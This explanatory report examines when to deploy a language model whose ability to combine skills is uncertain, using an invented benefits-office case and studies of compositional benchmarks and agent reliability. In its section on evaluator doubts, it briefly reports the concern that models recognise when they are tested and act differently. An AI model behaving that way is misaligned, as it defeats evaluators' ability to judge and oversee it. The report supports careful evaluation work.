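# When to Deploy a Language Model Whose Ability to Combine Skills Is Uncertain

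## The decision to deploy, and what is uncertain about it

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. Organisations use such models to answer customers, write software, summarise records and prepare official decisions. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, is the organisation that builds the model and decides whether to release it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work, and it must decide whether to give the model a particular job.

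Most jobs require composition, which means using two or more skills or steps together in one task. A model's ability to do this is hard to check in advance, because a model that does well on each skill separately may still do badly when a task needs them together, and there are too many combinations to test them all. This matters most in consequential settings, meaning uses where errors can seriously affect someone's health, money, liberty, work or access to services.

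### An invented example: the benefits office

Suppose a public office that pays a benefit to people on low incomes is considering using a language model to prepare its decisions. A claim arrives as a form with some payslips, a letter from a former employer and perhaps a handwritten note. The model would read the claim, work out what the person is asking for, and extract the relevant dates and income. It would then pick the rule that applies to the household, calculate the award, and draft a decision letter with reasons.

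The office could test each step separately. It could give the model a stack of payslips and compare the extracted amounts with the correct ones, describe a household in a tidy paragraph and ask which rule applies, or supply the rule and the figures and check the arithmetic. Suppose the model passes all of these tests.

A later claimant's job ended in the middle of a month, and their last wages arrived some weeks later, after they had moved in with a partner. The model can read every date in the papers, but the date that matters depends on which rule applies, and that depends partly on the dates. The model has to work this out for the real claim, which it did not have to do in the office's separate tests, because the extraction test specified which date to extract and the rule test supplied the correct one. If it mistakes the date of the final payment for the date the job ended, the award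 will be wrong even if every remaining step is correct, and the letter will read as well as a correct one.

### Why a general-purpose model makes this harder

A single-purpose program for the same office would have a definite task and a natural way to test it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The builders hold back some of their data with known outcomes and count how often the program gets those outcomes right. The program has one function, so it is clear what to test, and its inputs are of a known kind, so the test covers the intended use. Another evaluator with the same data can repeat the test.

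Developers of general-purpose models have no specific task to test against, because they train a model to predict text and the uses come later. Evaluators therefore try to measure capabilities, such as reasoning or language understanding. A capability is what a model can do across a stated family of tasks, rather than its score on one set of test questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between capability tests and performance on specific real tasks "often quite tenuous", partly because the test questions rarely resemble the work and partly because each deployer changes the model's behaviour with its own instructions and further training.

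The argument applies more strongly to the developer than to the benefits office. Once the office has chosen a job for the model, it again has a defined task, and it can build a test from years of closed claims. It cannot safely skip that work and rely on the developer's scores.

The developer cannot do the office's testing in advance because the number of possible skill combinations grows too fast. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can show several randomly chosen language skills in one short text. It notes that a list of 1,000 skills contains more than ten billion different sets of four and more than a trillion sets of five. The benefits office needs only one of these sets, a hospital or a bank needs another, and the developer may never learn which. Wang and colleagues point out that the developer and customer of a single-purpose system often worked together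 and could both foresee the likely harms. Now the developer knows little about the office's claims, and the office knows very little about how the model was trained.

The benefits office would also be deploying more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 independent experts, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which joins one or more models to other components. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The office would need a harness, the software around a model that splits tasks, supplies context and tools, and passes results on. Changing the harness changes what the system can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, concludes that evaluation has to match the actual deployment, since evidence from one configuration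 may leave important questions open about another. If the office tests the model with typed summaries and then connects it to scanned letters, it has tested a different system from the one it will use.

### Tests can mislead in both directions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better in tests before release than in real conditions. Some tests are outdated or narrow, and sometimes the questions appear in the training data, so a good score partly reflects memory. Combining skills adds another reason for doubt. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found, in small models under controlled conditions, that separately learned skills that worked alone mostly failed when a single request required two of them.

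Researchers do test combinations of skills directly, but most of those tests are synthetic benchmarks, whose items come from a rule, a template or another model rather than from real work. This lets researchers control which parts the model has met before and which combinations are new. However, Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024) observe in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* that such data may not capture the variation and complexity of real problems. For example, a generated claim states a start date and an income, but on a real claim a stain may cover the date and the claimant may describe the income as "it depends".

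Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. *Skill-Mix*, from 2023, is an early example. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could often combine five skills on a given topic, and Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of its correct answers used a combination of skills and topic that appeared nowhere in its training text. They based the estimate on a probability calculation because outsiders could not search the training data. Popular rankings had not shown how widely models differed in their ability to combine skills, and on one of them most reasonable models scored about the same. Rankings could also make a model look stronger than it was. Several models that ranked high on a public leaderboard did worse on *Skill-Mix* than an older model ranked below them, and Yu and colleagues suspected that developers had trained these models for the leaderboard.

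There is a theoretical reason to expect a model to have untested abilities. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, assume that a short paragraph of ordinary prose draws on several skills, mixed more or less at random. Under that assumption, a model that gets better at predicting text improves at combinations of skills about as readily as at single skills, even if its training data has no examples of most of the combinations. It is unclear how far this applies to work in a benefits office, because everyday prose may often mix metaphor with inference but rarely combines a payslip, a transitional rule and a calculation.

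Claimants receive wrong awards if the tests overstate the model's ability, but they lose out too if the tests understate it, because the office turns down a system that would have paid them sooner. An untested ability can also be a hazard, because nobody will have built a safeguard around it. For instance, an office that connects its model to the payment system may find that the model can do more than draft letters.

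People who test models professionally share these doubts. Anthropic, which uses such tests in deciding whether a model is ready, acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Outside evaluators were blunter in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said it was "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that widening the scope from a model to a system, and then to several systems acting together, adds sources of variation to the result at each step, and she summed up the situation as "a mess." Some evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they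 are being tested and behave differently as a result.

None of them proposed to stop testing. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce thought it was hard to say at any given moment whether the evaluations were sufficient, but he also counted their results among the best evidence the industry has. Some of the weakness comes from limited time and money, not from the science. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, said it got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least twenty are often necessary.

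### Capability, reliability and the cost of failure

"Does it work?" combines three questions that need different evidence: whether the model can do the task at all (capability), how often it succeeds when the office uses it day after day (reliability), and what happens to people when it fails.

The first two can be far apart. If a model gets a certain kind of claim right nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, then in five attempts at one such claim it is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the chance that it succeeds all five times is only about 59 per cent. A developer who wants to know whether the ability exists may reasonably look at the chance of at least one success, but the benefits office sends one letter per claim and can't pick the best of five attempts.

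Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of gap in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran the models as agents, which use tools to take actions as well as producing text, and repeated every task five times. One of their measures is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the model always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the model solves it half the time, so the measure separates consistency from skill. Accuracy rose a good deal over the two years, but consistency remained low in all the models. Overall reliability, which they define more broadly to include steadiness under rewording and well-judged confidence, improved only slightly. They tried only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, so the finding may not carry over to a system that an office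 has built carefully around a single job.

Consistent failures are easier to manage than erratic ones, provided the office can tell where they will occur. If the model always mishandles self-employed claimants, an officer can take those claims. If the office can't predict the failures, it would need the model's stated confidence to separate good answers from bad ones, so that it knows which drafts to send to a person. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' average confidence matched their average success more closely than before. On one of the two task sets, though, their confidence had not become noticeably better at separating correct answers from mistakes.

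The severity of errors also matters. A misspelt street name and a wrongly refused claim each count as one error in an accuracy score, but the refused claim can cost somebody a month's rent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are commonly harmless and a few are catastrophic. An average hides the catastrophic ones, so Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score and treated it as a separate constraint. One of their results is especially relevant to the benefits office. In simulated customer service, where the models could issue refunds and change bookings, the most common violation in every model was getting the money wrong, though serious violations were rare in the newest models. This finding comes from only 26 tasks judged by a language model, so it is more a reason for the office to check its own calculations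 with particular care than an estimate of how often they will fail.

### From internal trial to unsupervised use

How much this matters depends on what happens to the model's output before it reaches the claimant. Deployment is a matter of degree, and the office can choose how far to go.

| Stage | What happens to the model's output | Who can catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Internal trial | Staff run closed claims through the model and compare its decisions with those on file | Staff, with no claimant affected |
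| Silent trial | The model processes live claims, but its output influences no decision | Staff, by comparison with the officer's own decision |
| Reviewed drafting | An officer reads every draft, then corrects or approves it | The officer |
| Sampled checking | Most letters go straight out, and an officer checks a share of them | The officer for that share, the claimant for the rest |
| Unsupervised use | Every letter goes straight out | The claimant, by noticing and appealing |

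A model can be acceptable at one stage of deployment but not at another. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work before anything takes effect, and still be unfit to act alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that a system must meet before it moves from a closed pilot into production, and raise those levels as the system acts more independently.

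Human review is a weaker safeguard than it appears in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. An officer who has approved two hundred good drafts in a row will probably read the next one faster. If that draft contains the wrong date, the officer could miss it, and the office would be closer to using the model unsupervised than it would be if the officer had followed its review procedures carefully.

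Developers can also choose between using a model inside the company, offering it as a service to outside customers, and publishing it for anyone to download. The office can go back from sampled checking to full review if errors turn up. A developer can change or withdraw a service it hosts, but cannot recall a model that other people have already downloaded.

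## How synthetic tests of skill combination are built

Compositional generalization is the ability to solve new combinations of parts that were each learned before. Researchers were testing for it long before today's chatbots. The designer of a test usually starts with a set of parts and rules for combining them, which a program uses to generate examples with correct answers. The designer puts some of the combinations in the training data and holds others back for the test, after checking that every part of the held-back ones appears somewhere in training. A model should solve the held-back combinations if it has learned the parts and the rules, but fail if it has only memorised familiar combinations.

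For the benefits office, the training examples could include many claimants who lost a job and many who moved in with a partner, and the test would consist of claimants who did both in the same month.

### Working through a SCAN command

The best-known early test is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. The task is to translate a command in simplified English into a list of actions. There are 13 words and six actions, and the grammar allows 20,910 commands. The command "jump around left after jump twice" works out as follows:

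1. "X after Y" means do Y first and then X, so "jump twice" comes before "jump around left".
2. "X twice" means do X two times, which gives JUMP JUMP.
3. "X around left" means turn left and do X, four times over, which gives LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.
4. The full answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

Someone has everything they need to solve this if they know what "jump" means and have learned "after", "twice" and "around left" from commands about walking and running.

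Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then common in machine translation, only on SCAN. When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8 per cent of them right. When they trained on commands needing up to 22 actions and tested on commands needing more, the best score was 20.8 per cent. In the hardest test, the training data contained "jump" only as a one-word command, while the other verbs appeared in every kind of combination. The best network solved 1.2 per cent of the combinations containing "jump".

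Running this last test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave a best score of 90.3 per cent. The action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the network had seen many examples of how to use it. Even then, it had not learned the rule as a person would. One network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

The same kind of network can score very well or very badly depending on which skill combinations the designer holds back from training. A random sample is the easiest choice but the least informative, because nearly every combination in it closely resembles one in training.

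### Closer to English: COGS and CFQ

SCAN's language is tiny, so it was unclear whether results on it would carry over to real language. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) comes closer to real language by having a model translate English sentences into logical formulas that record who did what to whom. The training set has 21 kinds of deliberate gap. Some are lexical, meaning that the test puts a known word into a known sentence pattern where it hasn't appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Other gaps are structural. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" come only after the verb in training, but the test puts them at the start of the sentence, a pattern the training data never contained.

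Networks trained only on COGS scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary test sentences but averaged between 16 and 35 per cent on the gaps. They scored almost zero on the structural gaps. Making one of the networks five times larger did not help, and giving 100 examples of each new word instead of one helped only with the lexical gaps. The scores moved by several points when Kim and Linzen retrained the same network from a different random starting point, so a single training run was weak evidence about the design.

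Kim and Linzen chose their gaps by hand, whereas Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) used a calculation in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. Their dataset, CFQ, has about 239,000 questions, many of them about films, and the model must turn each into a database query. They call the rules that generate a question "atoms" and the ways those rules combine "compounds". To create what they call the maximum-compound-divergence split, a program divides the questions so that atoms are about equally common in the training and test sets, but the mix of compounds differs as much as possible.

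To measure the difference, let *p* be a compound's share of the training set and *q* its share of the test set. The divergence is

D = 1 − Σ *p*^α *q*^(1−α),

where the sum runs over all compounds. D is 0 if the two sets have the same mix and 1 if they have no compounds in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.1 for compounds. Suppose a compound makes up half of the test set but only 1 per cent of the training set. It adds about 0.34 to the sum, compared with 0.5 if it made up half of both. With α at 0.5, the value they used for atoms, it would add only 0.07. The low setting therefore gives a lot of weight to whether a compound appears in training at all, and much less to how often.

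Three kinds of network scored above 95 per cent on a random split of CFQ but below 20 per cent on the maximum-divergence splits, even with about 96,000 training questions. Accuracy fell as divergence rose, and divergence predicted accuracy far better than differences in question or answer length did.

### How later models changed the scores

Within a few years these scores were out of date. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier team had reached 99.7 per cent on SCAN with a large pretrained model and only 14 worked examples of the translation. That team used least-to-most prompting, in which the model breaks a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order, with each answer added to the text it reads next. Drozdov and colleagues extended the method and reached 95 per cent on CFQ and 99.2 per cent on COGS.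 However, people supplied much of the structure by writing prompts that taught the model to analyse a sentence in stages, and a program picked worked examples to match the sentence's parts. The scores therefore apply to a model with carefully built support, and the same model with a plain prompt might do much worse.

Changing the training also worked. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard network on a stream of small tasks in which word meanings kept changing. Memorising meanings did not help, so the network had to learn to work them out from a few examples and recombine them. It got fewer than 1 per cent of items wrong on the SCAN and COGS tasks that involve new words and new word combinations. The experiment left out new sentence structures, which had been the harder part of COGS. *Compositional Generalization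 Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical part of COGS, which covers new words and word combinations, as learning to fill in fixed templates.

Some of the early failures may also have had little to do with combining meanings. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the notation COGS requires for its answers had a very large effect on scores. Drozdov and colleagues had used a simpler notation, so their result is not directly comparable with the original. High scores are also open to doubt. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, a survey of such tests, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally that a correct answer is evidence of an ability only if the task can't be solved without it.

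### Why holding combinations back stopped working

In the early experiments, researchers trained each network from scratch on a dataset they had made, so they knew every example used to train it. Developers now train large language models on a substantial part of the web before anyone tests them. A researcher can still leave a combination out of the worked examples in a prompt, but it may have appeared thousands of times in the pretraining data.

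This causes two separate problems, contamination and combination leakage. Contamination means that the training data contains the test questions themselves or close copies. Combination leakage, a term from *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026), means that the question is new but the training data contained the same combination in other words. Searching for copied questions does not reveal combination leakage. *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) points out that even published training data is so large that outsiders can check for little more than exact matches.

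In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) replaced some of the words in existing tests with meaningless strings of letters, leaving the structure unchanged. Scores fell sharply for pretrained models but not for models trained from scratch, which suggests that familiar words had been helping the pretrained models. The drop may overstate that help, because random strings are also unusual input for a model that learned from ordinary text.

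It doesn't matter to the benefits office whether a combination appeared in its model's training data, as long as the award is right. But the model's score may not carry over to other combinations. Official guidance often includes worked examples of common cases. If the office builds its test from those, the model could score very well and still fail on a claimant whose circumstances match no published example.

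### Tests that do not depend on a held-back set

A test can draw on so many possible combinations of skills that the training data cannot have contained most of them. *Skill-Mix* does this by asking the model to write a short text that combines randomly chosen skills on a randomly chosen topic. Yu and colleagues started with 101 language skills, such as metaphor, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. They published only ten of each so that developers could not train for the test. The model receives a definition and an example of every skill, so it cannot fail just because it does not recognise a name. Another language model marks the text, giving points for each skill, staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit, and people check a sample of the marks.

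*Skill-Mix* gives good control over novelty, and adding another skill makes the test harder. But there is no single correct answer, so the result depends on the marker's judgement. The skills also don't depend on one another, so a bad metaphor does not make the logic in the next sentence wrong. This differs from work such as handling a claim, where a wrong date can spoil every later step.

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) returned to a version of the held-back set. The experiment gave models extra training on texts that combined one, two or three skills, then tested them on combinations of up to five, including skills absent from that training. This shows whether practice with some combinations helps with others. However, the models could have met all the held-back skills in pretraining.

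Another approach is to turn a question into a template and change the values. GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in 2024, does this with school mathematics problems from a popular public test. A program changes the names and numbers and recalculates the answer. Models' scores varied between versions of the same problem, and they generally fell when the numbers changed. This is an easy way to catch memorised answers, and the office could do the same with its own closed claims by changing the dates and wages. However, new numbers do not create a new combination of steps. If every template has a claimant with one job and no partner, even ten thousand versions will not test whether the model can handle a claimant with two jobs and a new partner.

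Chained questions do change how the parts are combined. For *CompoST*, Schmidt and colleagues generated questions from a public database of facts, along with simpler questions that cover all their parts. One simple question asks for the spouse of Marian Shields Robinson's child, and another asks who is both the spouse of Michelle Obama and a parent of Malia Obama. The harder question combines a piece of each by asking who is both the spouse of Robinson's child and a parent of Malia. The model has to write the matching database query. A test that scores the parts as well as the whole can also measure the compositionality gap, which is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong despite answering every part correctly.

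Schmidt and colleagues scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing answers. The score fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and then to 0.09 as the test questions became more complex than the examples used to prepare the models. Even when the prompt contained all the necessary pieces, the score on the easiest dataset never rose above 0.57, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. However, the questions all have much the same form, and the test cannot fully separate trouble combining facts from trouble writing database queries.

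Tests that use invented languages go furthest in preventing a model from relying on familiar text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of fictional languages in plain English, with no examples of the output. The rules conflict with common patterns in ordinary text, so a model that continued in the most familiar way would get them wrong. Each of five model set-ups produced 50 outputs for each rule. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, though familiar patterns still strongly influenced the outputs.

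That is good evidence of capability, but not of reliability. The models included GPT-4o and a version of Llama, which are well behind the best available in late 2026, so newer models may not fail in the same way. The idea still suits benefits work, where the law often gives ordinary words unusual meanings. A test could define "partner" or "income" contrary to everyday use and check whether the model keeps to the definition.

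Xu and colleagues showed models every example in a small dataset, instead of hiding some combinations, and had them write a computer program that reproduces the dataset. Each input was a string of four letters, with two possible letters in each position, and each output was a grid of 16 cells. Each letter controlled four cells. A program that uses this structure needs only eight entries, one for each possible letter. Each entry lists the letter and its four cells, so the program's total size is 40. A program that lists all 16 examples has a size of 320, because each example has four letters and 16 cells. The score runs from 100 for the compact program to 0 for the list, and each wrong output adds 20 to the program's size.

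The results depended heavily on the grid's layout. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged about 96 when each letter controlled a row, 27 when it controlled a column, and less than 1 when it controlled four randomly placed cells, although the logic was the same. GPT-4o scored 0 on every layout. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The method shows what a model has worked out, which a correct answer alone does not. An office could have the model write down which date counts for each kind of claim, and an experienced officer could check this against the regulations. But a model that states a rule correctly could still misapply it to a messy claim, so the office would still need to test it on whole cases.

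### Whether the tests agree

If these tests all measured one general ability to combine skills, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun and colleagues checked this for the older kind of test. They ran six types of model on 18 splits of four datasets, two synthetic (SCAN and COGS) and two written by people, and compared the rankings for all 153 pairs of splits.

Sun and colleagues measured agreement between tests with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two tests rank the same model higher in a pair. It is 1 if the tests always agree, 0 if they agree half the time and −1 if they never do. The average was 0.22. Ignoring ties, this means that two tests agreed on which of two models was better about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Only ten of the 153 pairs of tests reached 0.7, the level the paper counted as high agreement. Noise from training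 explains only a small part of the disagreement, since repeating the same test with different random starting points gave an average of 0.76.

Agreement between tests depended on the source of the data. Tests written by people agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.54, while synthetic tests agreed with each other at only 0.22 and with the human-written ones at 0.19. Agreement was low even when the tests used the same definition of a new combination. It averaged 0.16 when all four datasets tested the ability to handle longer sequences than those in training.

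The exact figures may not hold today, because only six models were ranked and all were much weaker than current ones. Still, a better score on a single test of composition is not a good reason to choose one model over another, since it may predict little about how the two would compare on the next test. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The low agreement between tests could mean that some of them are bad, or that "combining skills" is several abilities that do not vary together.

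### What synthetic tests are good for

Synthetic tests are still worth building, most importantly because they give the designer control that is hard to get from real work. Because a program generates each item, the designer knows which parts it contains and can change one at a time. For example, a model might handle a claim involving a job that ended mid-month and a claim involving a new partner, but fail when a claim involves both. The office can then vary the order of the two events, or the gap between them, until it finds where the failures start. Closed claims seldom include a series of cases that vary so systematically.

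Another reason to generate test cases is that some combinations are rare in real data. Kim and Linzen generated their sentences by rule partly because some constructions may not appear at all in a collection of natural text. Similarly, ten years of the benefits office's files might contain only a handful of claimants who changed jobs, moved in with a partner and received late wages in the same month. A generator can produce a thousand such cases in an afternoon, and a new thousand whenever the office changes models, so that the new model isn't tested on old items that may have leaked into its training data.

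Generated claims also come with answers, because a conventional program can calculate each award from the rules and facts that went into the claim. A closed claim records only what an officer decided, and the officer may have been wrong. But if the person who wrote the program misread the regulation, the whole answer key will be wrong in the same way, and a model that applies the law correctly will appear to fail. An experienced officer should therefore work through a sample of the generated claims by hand before anyone relies on the scores.

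## Why models that can do each part fail on the combination

A model can fail on a combined task simply because each step adds a chance of error. Suppose the benefits office's model gets each of its five steps right on 98 per cent of claims, from working out what the person is asking for to drafting the letter. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting a whole claim right is the product of the five rates, 0.98^5, or 90.4 per cent. Almost one claim in ten goes wrong, even though the model does every step as well as it did in the separate tests. A failure of composition means that accuracy on the combined task is lower than this product predicts.

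Errors at different steps are seldom fully independent, but as long as the model gets each of the five steps right 98 per cent of the time, it will get between 90 and 98 per cent of whole claims right. The figure is 98 per cent if the errors at every step fall on the same difficult claims. It is 90 per cent if no claim has more than one error, because the five failure rates of 2 per cent then add up to 10 per cent. So if the office tries a large number of whole claims and only 80 per cent come out right, the model is doing at least one step worse within whole claims than it did alone.

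The office would still have to check whether performance dropped only because the separate tests were easier. If staff tested extraction on typed payslips but the whole claims include handwritten notes, the drop may have nothing to do with combining skills. Staff can rule this out by testing the individual steps and the whole task on the same claims.

### Questions that need two facts

Press and colleagues described the compositionality gap in 2022. They asked GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts that took two steps of recall, and the models kept failing on questions whose parts they could answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement with newer models and more kinds of task. One task gives the model a book's title and asks for the author's birth year. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the two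 steps are from the title to John Boyne and from John Boyne to 1971. Other tasks are to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, or to add 100 to a number and double the result.

In the Llama 3 family, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), failed on the combination in 72 per cent of the items whose parts it had answered correctly. For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, this gap was 39 per cent. The gap narrowed mostly among the smaller models, and it did not narrow between the 70-billion model and the version of the largest model trained to follow instructions.

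Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, had a smaller gap. It was 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 18 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, and DeepSeek's reasoning model reduced it from 41 to 31 per cent. These figures come from four tasks with 100 examples each and from models dating from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often today's best models fail.

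Part of the gap may come from unreliable recall rather than a failure to combine skills. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model can answer a question correctly once without being able to recall the fact reliably. Suppose a model recalls any given date correctly nine times in ten. It gets two dates right when a tester asks for them separately, then has to recall both again to say which came first. It will recall both correctly only 81 per cent of the time, so the tester records a gap of 19 per cent even if the model never makes a mistake in comparing dates. The office can guard against this by testing each part several times and counting it as solved only if the model succeeds every time.

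The gap also appears when the model has the facts in front of it, so unstable recall cannot fully explain it. Benefits work is closer to this situation, because the dates are on the claimant's papers. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examined systems that search for scientific evidence in several rounds before answering. On average, in 87.3 per cent of the wrong answers, the system had found the right evidence and then failed to use it correctly. This figure is a share of the errors, so it does not measure how often such systems fail, but it suggests that better searching would have fixed few of the mistakes.

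One possible reason is that the network processes text through a fixed series of layers. To give an author's birth year immediately, it has to identify the author in an earlier layer so that later layers can look up the year. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that the intermediate answer is often present but the later layers do not use it.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for these intermediate answers by converting the contents of each layer into words. When Llama 3 translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared partway through. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name was never detectable, even when the year was right. Most examples clearly either showed the intermediate answer or didn't, and whether they did was only weakly related to accuracy. A model that skips the intermediate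 step may therefore still be right, but an office could not check which date it relied on.

### Matching patterns or following a procedure

A broader explanation is that models never learn the general procedure. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplying numbers with several digits, logic grid puzzles and a classic optimisation problem. They drew each problem as a graph of small calculations. Multiplying larger numbers makes the graph bigger but still only requires multiplying pairs of digits, carrying and adding, so someone who has learned the procedure can apply it to longer numbers. The models did badly once the graphs became wider or deeper than those in their training. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of each calculation to pieces from their training, without necessarily learning a general method.

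If this is right, the benefits office's model could do well on a common sequence of events and fail on the same events in an unusual order.

Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, tested the idea by training networks from scratch, which let them control everything the networks had seen. In one task, the network follows a trail through a list of words, where the last two letters of each word match the first two letters of the next word on the trail. It has to output the neighbour of every word it visits. They also trained the networks on the parts of this task, such as copying the list, copying it backwards and following the trail without the neighbours.

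The network learned all the parts almost perfectly, but it needed about a million examples to learn the whole task, roughly ten times as many as for all the parts put together. Practice on the parts didn't help significantly. A simple search program that could use the parts ready-made learned the whole task from a single example. The pattern was similar for three other tasks, including multiplication.

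There are several objections to the pattern-matching account. The networks in this experiment had only 150 million parameters and had trained on nothing but puzzles, so the result shows how much training a small network needs, not what a large finished model can do. Thomm and colleagues also found that a network trained only on the whole task then learned the parts more easily, which suggests that its solution contained some of them. The network that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 and GPT-4's answers on *Skill-Mix* also provide evidence of recombination.

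Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside language models and found two routes in the same model, one that goes through the intermediate answer and one that appears to go straight to the result. This is inconsistent with a general claim that models only match patterns or that they always follow procedures.

The evidence still supports the weaker claim that models combine things more reliably when training has exposed them to similar combinations. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) gives an example using a set of 100,000 individuals. Some models correctly answered up to 97 per cent of single-fact questions about a held-out group. But they mostly failed for this group when asked for the birthday of somebody's friend, even if they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

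### Less reasoning for each task

In all these examples, one step depends on another. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) tested unrelated tasks in the same prompt, and accuracy still fell.

They took tasks from eight sets, ranging from one-word factual questions to the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For each model, they kept only the tasks it had solved in all three attempts when given each task alone. They then put three, six, ten or twenty of these tasks in one prompt, unchanged, and marked each answer separately. No task depended on the answer to another, so accuracy on each should have stayed the same.

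Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell for all eight models. Claude Opus 5, the only frontier model in the experiment, lost about 7 percentage points on each task when ten shared a prompt. A loss of that size matters a great deal when every answer must be right. If accuracy falls from 99 to 92 per cent on each of ten tasks and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right falls from 90 to 43 per cent.

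With six tasks, though, Opus 5's accuracy fell only from 89.5 per cent to 88.7 per cent. That comparison used all of GPQA-Diamond, including questions the model often got wrong, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7-point loss on questions it had already solved. The average loss across the eight models with six tasks was 10.5 points, and one small model lost 25.5.

The prompts were not too long for the models. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available space. Li and colleagues instead found that the models wrote less reasoning for each task. They counted it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If *T*(*k*) is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on a task when *k* tasks share the prompt, then approximately

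*T*(*k*) / *T*(1) = *k*^*m*.

The median value of *m* was −0.54. A model given ten tasks together therefore writes about 29 per cent (10^−0.54) as much reasoning for each as it would for one task alone, even though nobody told it to be brief. In total, it writes nearly three times as much.

The median comes from seven open-weight models (models that can be downloaded), and the results varied a lot between them. For the strongest, Qwen3.8 27B, *m* was typically −0.15, which means that each of ten tasks gets about 71 per cent of the reasoning it would get alone. Li and colleagues did not analyse Opus 5's reasoning in the same detail, but its output per task fell by 18 per cent with six tasks in the prompt. An exponent of −0.54 would have meant a 62 per cent fall.

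Grouping tasks cut the reasoning on each by roughly the same proportion, but performance did not fall on all of them. Models usually still reasoned enough to solve tasks that need only a little reasoning, but they reasoned too little on tasks that need a lot, which Li and colleagues call "fragile". On two sets of questions that need little reasoning, grouping did not harm most models' accuracy and often improved it.

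To test whether shorter reasoning caused the drop in accuracy, Li and colleagues gave models one task at a time and cut off their reasoning at about the length it had reached when tasks were grouped. Accuracy again fell mostly on the long tasks. It fell further than it had in the groups, presumably because cutting a model off partway through its reasoning hurts accuracy more than letting it plan a short argument. The result supports the explanation that shorter reasoning lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show why models shorten their reasoning when tasks are grouped.

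A given model tended to fail on the same tasks whatever the size of the group. The correlation between its losses at different group sizes was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between different models was only 0.24, although it reached 0.56 for two models that had gone through the same kind of training. So the office could test which kinds of claim are fragile for its own model at one group size and expect the results to hold at others, but it would have to repeat the test if it changed models.

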